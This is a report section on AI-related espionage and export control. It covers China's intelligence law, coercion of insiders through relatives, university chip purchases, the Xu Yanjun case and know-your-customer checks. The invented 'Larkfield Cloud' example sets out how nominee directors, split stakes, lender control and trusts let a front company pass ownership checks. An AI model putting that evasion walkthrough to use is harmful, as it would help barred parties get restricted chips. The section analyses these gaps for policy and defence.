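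In November 2026 prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, with stalking and acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, alleging that he watched employees of the American defence company Palantir for Russia. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) reports that the FBI found a notebook with ten employees' addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses. The public account of the charges does not mention threats, but such notes would help somebody choose whom to threaten or bribe.

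Pressure on relatives works even if the insider is safe, as long as the relatives live somewhere the government controls. A legal duty has the widest reach in principle, since it can cover every citizen or company of a country.

### China's National Intelligence Law

China passed its National Intelligence Law in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to seek "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation" from relevant organisations and citizens. The Chinese verb in Article 14, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require", and translations differ. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* uses "request", while Du and Yu (2020), in *China Laws Portal*, use "require". Within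 a month of the law's passage, Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, criticised its obligations as "ill-defined and open-ended".

Some people read China's intelligence law as binding Chinese citizens everywhere. A Canadian member of parliament described it this way in an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, makes the same claim and argues that the law led foreign countries to scrutinise all Chinese citizens and companies. The text partly supports this reading, because Article 7 has no territorial limit and Article 10 provides for intelligence work abroad.

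Huawei relied on a narrower reading of China's National Intelligence Law in 2018, when it gave American regulators an opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm argued that the law did not oblige Huawei to plant backdoors in its equipment and did not reach its foreign subsidiaries. The text offers some support for this reading too. Cooperation has to be "in accordance with the law", and Article 28 penalises obstructing intelligence work but not simply declining to help, although an official could call a refusal obstruction. The US counterintelligence centre warned only that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to cooperate (NCSC 2023).

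Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, objected to Zhong Lun's opinion, arguing that the law's wording matters much less than whether a Chinese company could refuse its government in practice. His objection seems right, and it also weakens the broad reading. An engineer in San Francisco who never intends to return to China and has nobody there to worry about can ignore Article 7, while an official can pressure an engineer with parents in Wuhan without citing any article. The law probably matters most inside China, where it leaves a company or employee little ground to refuse.

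The text also covers only citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese engineer who becomes an American generally loses Chinese citizenship and with it any duty under Article 7, but this does not make the engineer's parents any safer.

### Documented pressure on relatives

American courts have seen good evidence that people working for the Chinese government use relatives as leverage. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey go home. Prosecutors showed that the group had brought the man's elderly father from China to pass on a warning. Later, two men left a note at the house that promised his wife and children would be all right if he returned and spent ten years in prison. The note has the form of an offer, but his family was already entitled to be all right. (President Trump pardoned one of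 the three, a retired New York police sergeant, in 2025.)

Transnational repression is the term researchers use for a government's efforts to silence or control people who have moved abroad. In a 2021 report for the American organisation Freedom House, Nate Schenkkan and Isabel Linzer counted 608 physical cases since 2014, such as assaults and unlawful deportations, and attributed 214 of them to China. They excluded threats against relatives because these are much harder to count. In 2020, Amnesty International published accounts from Uyghurs abroad who said that Chinese police had demanded information about other Uyghurs and threatened family members at home.

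The Uyghur accounts are the closest to the case of an insider at an AI company, because the police wanted information. But the people in this research are mostly dissidents, members of persecuted minorities and fugitives. The evidence shows that the Chinese government has the means to pressure an engineer and has used them on others, but not how often, if ever, it has done so to obtain AI technology.

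### Claims about AI developers

The most detailed claims that insiders have been coerced come from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the American company Gladstone AI. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that Chinese officials begin with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's health care or career, and can move on to confiscating property, imprisoning relatives and intimidating people in the United States. According to the report, the leading American AI developers are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

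Harris and Harris spoke to more than 100 specialists, but most of their sources on this subject are anonymous, and they redacted parts of the text. Their most vivid story is about Chinese students at Berkeley who panicked when a power cut kept them from checking in with their handlers. A dormitory assistant told the story to counterintelligence staff, and a former national security executive told it to Harris and Harris, so it is at best third-hand. It is also about students rather than employees. The public incidents they cite are Linwei Ding's theft from Google and several hacking operations, and no one has shown that any of these involved a coerced employee.

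The sources' anonymity is no reason to dismiss the report. Intelligence officers rarely speak under their own names, and an engineer whose mother is at risk has good reason to stay silent. But readers cannot tell whether ten sources each saw a different case or had all heard about the same one.

Other claims add little evidence of coercion. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, put the chance that Chinese spies work at both OpenAI and Anthropic at 90 per cent, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). That is a personal estimate, and a spy need not be acting under threat. Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors could pressure its staff after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*), but companies routinely list risks that have never materialised. In *China's spy network in the Golden State*, Winton and Jarvie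 (2026) asked a former Los Angeles police intelligence chief which weaknesses China exploits. He named sex, money, ego and ambition, but not fear.

As of December 2026, no public case shows a foreign government coercing an employee of a leading AI developer into handing over its technology. Many of these employees have family in China, so an attempt would not be surprising, but the public evidence does not support the claim that officials do this routinely.

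### Should employers screen staff by nationality?

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fierce debate about foreign staff that the arrest set off.

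In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited China's National Intelligence Law when they urged the government to limit Chinese nationals' access to US national laboratories, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). Administration officials had also suggested barring foreign employees of AI developers from the most advanced models, but the industry objected and that month's executive order did not include the restriction (Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026)). The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which a later section covers, briefly had the effect of barring Anthropic's foreign employees from its most advanced models.

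The argument for screening by nationality, applied to China, goes roughly like this:

1. The Chinese government can put pressure on people who have relatives or property in China.
2. Chinese nationals are more likely than other employees to have them.
3. An employee under pressure could give away something very valuable.
4. The employer usually cannot tell who is under pressure.
5. So the employer should keep Chinese nationals away from its most sensitive work.

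The court cases support the claim about the government's power. The claim about value also holds for some jobs. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight might let a rival train a model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

Nationality, however, is a poor guide to who has vulnerable relatives. A rule based on it would cover a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Toronto but miss an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai, even though former officials told Harris and Harris that Chinese intelligence also targets Americans of Chinese origin. A rule about China would have missed Alfozan. So would a rule modelled on deemed exports, because he had a green card and US export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens. A Russian agent with a list of home addresses may target the people who live there regardless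 of where they were born.

The conclusion also depends on numbers that nobody has. If one in 200 Chinese employees were under pressure, excluding all Chinese employees would keep out 199 people who were not under pressure for each one who was. That might be justified for the few jobs with direct access to model weights, but a company that did it for every job would lose many employees who were not under pressure.

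American developers could not easily replace these people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A separate survey found that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at top AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, and that 72 per cent of the China-educated researchers were working at American institutions. Some will have changed citizenship since, so these are not counts of Chinese nationals. If American companies turned them away, many would probably take their know-how to Chinese competitors without anyone having to threaten them.

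Suspicion of this kind has also harmed innocent people. In 2014 federal agents arrested Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born American who forecast floods for the National Weather Service, on charges connected with alleged spying. Prosecutors dropped the case within months, but she lost her job, and the government did not settle with her until 2022. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which targeted economic espionage and trade-secret theft from 2018 to 2022, left many other scientists afraid of similar treatment.

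Just Security favours screening people by their contacts and their access. Most staff would need only a basic check, while the few who could move raw model weights would face the closest scrutiny. US arms-export rules already allow similar screening of contacts, since an employer can look for regular travel to a country, continuing contact with its agents, or business and financial ties there. Harris and Harris, though hawkish, don't want to exclude foreign researchers. They want a way to clear and hire them, with intrusive vetting that includes questions about where relatives live.

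Such screening would still fall mainly on people with family abroad, so it reduces the unfairness without removing it. It also conflicts with a California law that gives job applicants a right to see certain background reports. Tom Lyons, who works on countering economic espionage, told a Senate committee that employers should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. That is reasonable, because a spy could learn a lot from one. But applicants who cannot see the report cannot correct it, and a case of mistaken identity could end a career. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This would protect the information, but applicants still could not correct mistakes in it.

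### Helping an employee under pressure

Secret screening also discourages employees from reporting coercion, even though the person being coerced is the employer's best source of information about it. An employee will report a threat only if reporting seems safer than obeying. If Chinese employees lose access after mentioning a worried call from home, they will learn not to mention such calls.

The Google engineer at the gym had an easy decision because he had done nothing wrong and had no relatives in danger. A coerced employee has more to lose and may already have given something away. American courts generally accept duress as a defence only when the defendant faced an immediate threat of death or serious injury and had no reasonable way out, so a threat to a father's pension would not qualify. An employer can't promise immunity from prosecution, but it can promise that an employee who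 comes forward early will keep their pay, and find them an independent lawyer.

AI companies now have more staff who could handle an employee's report of being threatened or legally compelled. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and that OpenAI's hiring rose from nine to 22. Some of Anthropic's recruits are assigned to watch its own employees, according to Constantin. It would be better for other staff to receive these reports, because few employees will confide in someone who might recommend their dismissal.

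Protecting relatives is much harder, because a company in San Francisco cannot guard a house in Chengdu. It can keep the report secret so that the officials making the threats do not learn of it, and it can ask the US government to help relatives leave if they want to and are able to. In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers. That would give the workers more security, but it would not protect relatives who remain in China.

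An employer can also make it impossible for any one person to release model weights, so that an employee under pressure can truthfully say that they are unable to comply. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that there is little point in threatening somebody who visibly cannot do what you want. The employer should therefore make this restriction public, since officials who don't know about it may carry on with their threats.

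A signed declaration that an employee has no foreign obligations does almost nothing against coercion. Most people would sign it honestly when they join, and the pressure may come years later. Someone already under pressure will sign because refusing would expose them, and will then have a false statement to hide as well. The declaration may help a prosecutor later, but it is unlikely to stop an engineer who is afraid for a parent's freedom.

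## Universities as customers, employers and cover

A university admits thousands of new people every year and expects many of them to publish what they learn, whereas an AI company can keep its model weights from most of its staff. A university can help a barred party in three ways, often without knowing it. As a customer, it buys chips, and its students and staff open accounts with AI developers. As an employer and host, it gives staff, students and visitors access to its laboratories and computers. It can also serve as cover when someone uses its reputation to approach a person who would ignore a stranger.

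### Student accounts and laboratory chips

Anthropic named educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Their customers are hard to vet. A student has no company registration, a start-up may be a month old, and a security researcher has a good reason to ask for help with hacking. Developers also tend to offer such customers discounts or free credits, so a fake student account costs less to run than a fake business account.

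Anthropic has not published how many of the 24,000 accounts in its February disclosure were educational. It is also unclear whether the educational accounts belonged to invented students, or to real students whose passwords had leaked or who had rented out their access. Checking with the university would expose only the invented students, because the others would be enrolled. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used several types of account at once, which made it harder to recognise them as one operation.

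Chinese universities have also bought chips that American law bars from China. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counts at least 56 of these chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Regional resellers often handled the sales, and the chips were often a small part of a larger order. One buyer, a state institute for communications technology, got four Nvidia A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

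Some of the buyers do military research. Baptista (2026), reporting for Reuters, found a March 2026 notice from Beihang University for a workstation with four A100s and a July 2025 notice from Harbin Institute of Technology for a server with eight. Both universities are on the US export blacklist. It is unclear how the machines reached them.

C4ADS argues that the universities used their academic status to justify the imports. That may be right, but if a reseller already had the chips in China, the American exporter may never have seen a university's name. The purchase isn't illegal in mainland China, according to the South China Morning Post's *China acquired US-restricted Nvidia AI chips*, so the buyers had little reason to hide. Some of the chips may also be old. When Reuters found similar purchases in 2024, Nvidia replied that the tenders were for products exported and widely used before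 17 November 2023, according to TechNode's *Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte suspected of illegally exporting advanced Nvidia chips* (2024). That explanation becomes less plausible every year, although A100s went to China lawfully until 2022 and resellers may still be selling them second-hand.

Fifty-six chips is negligible beside the estimated 140,000 smuggled into China in 2024. In a longer report that September, C4ADS (2026) called its figures almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the records mention explicitly. Even so, the true number would have to be at least a hundred times higher for universities to account for much of the total.

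At least seven Chinese universities that support the armed forces or defence industry have sought Nvidia's H200 chips, in many cases only one server with eight chips, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs*. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, thinks one such server is enough to adapt a leading open Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. Bloomberg found no evidence of export violations, and it is unclear whether any of the universities got the H200s.

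### The invitation to Nanjing

The best-documented use of a university as cover involved aircraft engines rather than AI. Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director in the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. From at least December 2013, he recruited employees of leading aviation companies to travel to China, often on the pretext of giving a university talk, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

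One of them was David Zheng, a Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati, whom Chinese spies found through LinkedIn (KOAA's *Chinese spy sentenced to 20 years in federal prison*). GE made a composite fan module for jet engines that no other company had managed to copy. In March 2017 Zheng received an invitation to give a presentation at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. He went that May, and his hosts introduced him to Xu. Xu and others paid his travel expenses and a stipend. (While Xu's guests were at dinner, his colleagues would sometimes hack or copy the computers they had left in their hotel rooms.)

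After the trip, the FBI continued the correspondence, posing as Zheng. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information. With GE's cooperation, the FBI sent him a two-page document carrying a warning about proprietary information. The next month he asked for a copy of the file directory on Zheng's work computer, which would have let him choose what to request next. On 1 April Xu travelled to Belgium to meet Zheng, bringing cash and photographs of Zheng. The authorities arrested Xu there.

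In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. A year later the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The United States returned him to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

Checking the invitation would not have helped Zheng much, because the university and the talk were both real. He was deceived about who wanted him there and why, which no directory of universities would reveal. An employer has a better chance of detecting such a deception if staff must report paid trips, because it can compare several invitations and ask the FBI about the hosts.

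Xu also had an agent in the United States, Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen studying in Chicago. Ji supplied background reports on people the ministry might recruit, from a list of at least nine names. He later joined the US Army through a programme for foreigners with skills it needed, and a jury convicted him in 2022. Ji was a genuine student, so his university could have confirmed his identity and enrolment without discovering his work for the ministry.

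### Why universities ask so little

American export law gives universities little reason to ask. Technology and software that arise from fundamental research fall outside the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. The regulations define fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

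Because of this fundamental research exclusion, the deemed-export rule largely doesn't apply on campus. A professor who develops a chip-design method in an open project can teach it to a Chinese doctoral student without a licence, whereas a chip company might need one to teach the same student a method of its own. Because the regulations don't cover the results, the Entity List doesn't stop the professor from sharing them with a visitor from Beihang either.

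The exclusion doesn't cover equipment, so a university can't send an H100 to a partner in Beijing. It also doesn't cover controlled designs that a company supplies in confidence, and a project can lose its protection if the sponsor is allowed to block publication. Many universities avoid contracts that allow this, and Stanford says it conducts no classified or secret research.

The case for the exclusion is that open results will reach China anyway, and that secrecy would slow American research too. This is convincing for finished papers, but less so for what a laboratory knows before it publishes. That includes which experiments failed, which rarely appears in print and can save a competitor months of work. But a licensing officer would struggle to control conversations about unpublished work without controlling most of the laboratory.

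Computing clusters, the shared machines on which academics run large calculations, are open for practical reasons. Typically a professor sponsors an account, adds students to it and may forget to remove them. The staff who run the cluster can see how many chips a job uses but may not know what it is for. Few university clusters could train a leading model, but smaller jobs can be valuable. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 16 H100 chips for 26 minutes to train their s1 model in mathematics.

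Short visits leave even less time to check a visitor's background. The host professor may know the visitor only through a co-author, and the visitor may leave before a careful check is finished. The host also wants the visit to happen, as a salesperson wants a sale.

Affiliations are even harder to check, because what a researcher declares can be true but incomplete. In 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to the authorities about his ties to China and of failing to report income from a Chinese university on his tax returns (Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022)). A check of his employment at Harvard would have confirmed that he worked there. A visitor may likewise have a second employer that a search for the university on their business card won't reveal.

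### What researchers must declare

The US government's main answer is to attach conditions to its research grants. As of 2026, the duties include these:

| Duty | Who must meet it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that disclosures of positions and funding are complete | Researchers covered by a grant application | Under a law passed in 2021 |
| Certify that they take no part in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme | The same researchers, and their institution | Since August 2024 |
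| Complete research-security training | Senior and key researchers | National Science Foundation (NSF) from October 2025, National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 25 May 2026, NASA from August 2026 |
| Report foreign funding to the NSF | Universities with NSF grants | Yearly |
| Run a research-security programme | Universities with large federal research budgets | Deadlines vary by agency |

COGR, an association of research institutions, traces the first three duties to statutes and a presidential memorandum. The training dates come from COGR, UCSF (2026) and NDSU's *Federal Implementation of Research Security Policies*. A malign talent programme is, roughly, one run from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that rewards a researcher for passing on technology, recruiting others or hiding the arrangement.

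Most of these duties depend on the researcher telling the truth. Since October 2025, the NSF has also assessed proposals and awards for signs of undisclosed ties. Its separate framework for judging the risk of sensitive projects began with quantum research, with other technologies to follow, according to the University of Louisville's *Federal Agency Guidance*. Neither measure would necessarily cover a master's student with a cluster account and no role in a grant. Universities do not want many more rules, and the AAU, an association of leading research universities, warns Congress against duplicating existing ones in *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026).

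Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires students and researchers from most countries to get a government certificate before they start postgraduate-level work in certain sensitive subjects. Nationals of the United States, the European Union and a few other countries are exempt. Since May 2024, Canada's federal funding agencies have refused grants for work that advances listed technologies, including AI, if a researcher on the project has ties to any of about a hundred named organisations, most of them Chinese.

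The British scheme is the most like a customer check done by someone other than the seller, because officials can consult intelligence that no professor has. It would probably still have passed a student like Ji, who had no record when he applied. Canada's list is easier for a university to use, but a researcher can evade it by leaving out an affiliation.

### Claims about pressure on Chinese students

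In May 2025 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged in *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford* that China was running a widespread intelligence-gathering campaign at the university. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen professors, students and outside experts, most of them anonymously. A Chinese student told them that many Chinese nationals have handlers who want to know everything going on at Stanford. Matthew Turpin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, said on the record that police in China had called in students' parents to encourage the students to turn over information. That would be coercion if his account is accurate.

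The newspaper also reported that the China Scholarship Council, a government body, requires the students it funds to send Chinese diplomats regular accounts of their research. Sending an account of open research intended for publication usually breaks no export rule, but it gives officials an easy way to learn which students are worth approaching.

In the article's most detailed incident, someone calling himself Charles Chen posed as a Stanford student and offered to pay for a woman's trip to Beijing. Experts who helped her thought he was probably a Chinese intelligence agent. But she was studying China, as were nearly all his other targets, so the incident is poor evidence about AI.

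The article's only named defendant is also a weak example. Prosecutors charged Chen Song, a visiting researcher at Stanford, in 2020 with hiding her links to the Chinese military on a visa application, but they dropped the case in July 2021, which the article doesn't mention. The article also says China's National Intelligence Law leaves students no option but to comply, a claim that goes well beyond the law's text.

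Stanford University said in its *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025) that it was looking into the reports and had contacted federal law enforcement. Two of the article's named sources, Turpin and the Stanford political scientist Larry Diamond, then wrote to The Stanford Review with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. In their letter, *How Universities Should Respond to Chinese Government Interference*, they thanked the reporters but warned that applying the word "espionage" too broadly "risks flawed prosecutions".

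Pressure on students over politics is better documented than pressure to hand over research. CSET's *Even on U.S. Campuses, China Cracks Down on Students Who Speak Out* describes how a Chinese intelligence officer telephoned a graduate student at the University of Georgia and pressed him or her to inform on fellow dissidents. An officer could press a student for information about a laboratory in the same way. Nobody has shown publicly how often this happens, or that it has produced any important AI research.

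### The China Initiative

The flawed prosecutions they had in mind probably include some from the Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases under the initiative against 148 people, about a quarter of whom had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. Many of the others were abroad or awaiting trial, so their cases can't all be counted as failures. The department listed Xu's conviction among the initiative's successes.

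Prosecutors did much worse in cases against academics. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about two dozen academic scientists were prosecuted, mostly over matters such as undisclosed Chinese ties in grant applications. Lieber's conviction stood, but prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after arresting him. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and in 2024 an appeals court threw out the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas.

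An incomplete form can be a sign of a hidden employer, so it was reasonable to ask about omissions. But prosecutors were wrong to treat them as a substitute for evidence that anyone had passed on secrets. In February 2022 the Justice Department retired the name "China Initiative" and raised its standard for bringing criminal charges against academics (Ambrose, 2022, *Discarding ‘China Initiative’ Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security*).

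By then many researchers were frightened. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. The sample was not random, and they warn that its likely biases exaggerate the harm. Scientists who think about leaving also may not go. Xie and colleagues found that the number returning to China had been climbing for years before 2018 and mostly climbed faster afterwards.

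In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured researchers' output after the NIH began a separate set of investigations in 2018. These investigations had involved at least 214 scientists by July 2021, mostly over undisclosed support from China. The study compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to about 78,000 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group's output of papers fell by 2.1 per cent relative to the second's, and citations to its papers fell by 10.1 per cent.

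The pandemic could explain part of the gap, since it disrupted work with China in particular, but the decline began in 2019. Some of the lost citations may also be ones that Chinese colleagues would have given to joint papers, and losing those would not mean that the research got worse. The study doesn't cover AI, but it suggests that investigating a few hundred people can affect tens of thousands who have done nothing wrong.

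For AI, the larger loss may be expertise that researchers lawfully take abroad. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and now heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A widely shared Chinese article thanked Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending scientists like Zhu home. The article doesn't prove why he left, and Chinese universities were also offering generous funding.

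The argument has returned under the second Trump administration. In September 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package that included an instruction to the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative's policies, but lawmakers later withdrew the instruction (NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a defence lawyer who had represented Gang Chen, said that a "China Initiative 2.0" was clearly under way. He described a large rise in investigations of researchers with links to China, including home searches and stops at the border (Seth 2026, *'China Initiative 2.0'*). Most of the investigations had not yet led to charges, so it is too early to tell whether investigators now have better evidence than they had against Chen.

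## What a know-your-customer check does, and its record in banking

Proposals to check who buys AI chips or rents computing power borrle their method from banking. Egan and Heim (2023), for instance, proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies adopt such checks, which they described as a standard developed by banks. In the 1980s and 1990s, governments began making banks responsible for keeping out criminals' money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body, sets the rules, and more than 180 countries have committed to them. Banking therefore offers a long record to learn from, although banks mostly check the source of a customer's money, and a chip seller needs to know where the goods will go.

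### The steps, and an invented applicant

Suppose a four-month-old Delaware company called Larkfield Cloud says it will rent AI computing power to small businesses. A Chinese firm that could not lawfully buy the chips itself controls Larkfield. The firm owns no shares in Larkfield but has lent it $30 million, under an agreement that lets the firm decide what Larkfield buys and who uses the machines. Larkfield's two directors are nominees, people who lend a company their names and take instructions from someone else. Company-formation agents sell this service lawfully, often to owners who only want privacy. Larkfield applies to an American bank for an account and to a server maker for chips.

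| Step | What it can establish | What the checker takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Collect identity | The names, addresses and numbers the applicant gives | That they are true |
| Verify identity | That the company exists and a named person has a genuine document | That this person isn't acting for somebody else |
| Find the beneficial owner | Who owns and runs the company, according to the applicant | The ownership chart, unless something contradicts it |
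| Ask the purpose | Whether the plan makes sense | That the applicant will follow it |
| Score the risk | How much the applicant resembles earlier bad customers | That the next bad customer will resemble them too |
| Watch conduct | What the customer does in the checker's sight | Everything else it does |
| Refuse or report | That this seller will not serve the customer | That other sellers will refuse too, or that an official will act on the report |

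The American rules for these steps come largely from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), a bank must collect the name, date of birth, address and an official identity number of each beneficial owner. The person opening the account provides these details and need not be an owner. If an owner isn't present, the bank can accept a photocopy of a passport or driving licence. It can also contact the owner, compare the details with other sources or ask another bank for a reference.

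Larkfield passes the check because its registration is genuine and its directors are real people with real passports. Verification is good at catching invented people and clumsy forgeries but worse at catching stolen identities, especially when the thief has images of real passports, like those taken from Coinbase.

FinCEN says that a company must name its true owners, not "nominees" or "straw men". It makes the company responsible for doing so. The bank need not investigate the ownership independently, and may rely on the company's answer unless it knows of facts that would reasonably make it doubt that answer. International guidance also expects nominee directors to tell the company who instructs them, and the company to keep a record, according to NameScan's *What is a Beneficial Owner?*, a summary by a firm that sells screening tools. Honest nominees will comply, but Larkfield's won't.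 A banker who phoned Larkfield's supposed chief executive and asked how the company planned to find customers might still find that the executive had no answer.

The bank must also understand the purpose of the account. "Renting out computing power" is an acceptable purpose, and it explains in advance why large sums will go to a server maker. The server maker can ask harder questions, such as which building will house the machines and who has agreed to supply the electricity. The bank then gives Larkfield a risk score. The company's age and foreign loan should raise the score, while its American address and directors may lower it. A high score is supposed to lead to closer scrutiny.

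The bank's best chance of catching Larkfield is to watch its account. If $30 million arrives from abroad and goes to a server maker within a week, and hardly any rental customers ever pay, the activity doesn't match Larkfield's story. The server maker can't see that activity; it receives a payment from an American company, ships the servers, and then depends on site visits or repair requests to learn where they are. The bank doesn't know whether the servers are still in the building.

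A bank that becomes suspicious can refuse the customer or close the account, and it may have to file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN. American law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report. The server maker will not learn of the report either, so it can keep supplying Larkfield after the bank has closed the account.

### How ownership tests work, and who escapes them

*Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, the US rule as published in the government's online eCFR, defines two kinds of beneficial owner. One is any individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 per cent or more of a company's equity. The other is a single individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. A bank therefore has to identify between one and five people.

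To work out indirect ownership, the bank multiplies the stakes along each chain and adds the results for chains that lead to the same person. In an example from FinCEN, companies A and B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60 per cent of A, which gives him 30 per cent of the customer (0.6 × 0.5). Betty owns the other 40 per cent of A and a third of B, so she has 20 per cent of the customer through A and 16⅔ per cent through B, or 36⅔ per cent in all. Carl and Diane each own a third of B, so each has only 16⅔ per cent of the customer. The bank must identify Allan and Betty, though the customer's own share register lists only A and B.

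Now suppose that five holding companies each own 20 per cent of Larkfield, and that each is wholly owned by a different person. Each person then has a 20 per cent stake in Larkfield, so nobody meets the 25 per cent test and the bank has to identify only the nominee chief executive. A 10 per cent test would help somewhat, because it would catch all five, and Larkfield would need at least eleven owners to keep every stake below it. Each extra owner costs money and might talk to investigators, but people with small enough stakes would escape any threshold above zero.

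The rule covers ownership "through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise". If all five shareholders secretly hold their shares for one person, that person owns the whole company under the rule, and Larkfield lies if it omits their name. If the five are genuine investors, Larkfield can answer every ownership question truthfully.

No ownership threshold would catch the Chinese lender in that case, because it holds no equity. FATF's approach is broader. According to MemberCheck's *Preventing Misuse of Legal Persons*, another vendor's summary, FATF guidance covers whoever exercises ultimate control regardless of shareholding, including through debt that the lender can convert into voting shares. Under the American control test, a bank has to identify only one person, who can be the chief executive. The bank would have to read the loan agreement to see who really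 makes the decisions, and the rule does not normally require that.

Other arrangements can also leave the bank without a useful name. If a trust owns a quarter or more of the company, the trustee counts as the beneficial owner, and if the trustee is a law firm, the bank need not name any individual under the ownership test. A bank that finances the purchase or lease of equipment and pays the seller directly is also generally exempt from identifying the buyer's beneficial owners, unless the account can send money to third parties or might produce a cash refund. The exemption is reasonable for equipment such as tractors, but its wording seems to cover servers too.

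A chip seller can't rely on a bank's ownership check alone, because banks identify the individuals who own a buyer, while the chip rules apply to its ultimate parent. If a Singapore buyer belongs to a large Chinese company whose shares are spread among thousands of investors, a bank may correctly find that no individual owns 25 per cent, but a chip seller still needs a licence.

### What the US government knows about owners

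A bank that doubted Larkfield's ownership chart could check it against a good government register, if one existed. Congress ordered such a register in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Banks were to have access with the customer's consent. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the bureau will also delete what Americans have already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners.

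Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would spare millions of law-abiding owners a burden without compromising national security. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the law, and have asked the court to halt the deletion, which may already have begun. Illinois, one of the plaintiffs, puts the share of businesses now exempt at 99.9 per cent in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026).

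For AI chips, the loss mainly affects investigators. Ordinary sellers never had access to the register, so a server maker could not have looked up Larkfield. Even a truthful entry would not always have exposed a front. Janford Realtor's entry would have named its two alleged owners rather than anyone in China. Still, an investigator who already suspected one of those owners could have searched for other companies listed under that person's name.

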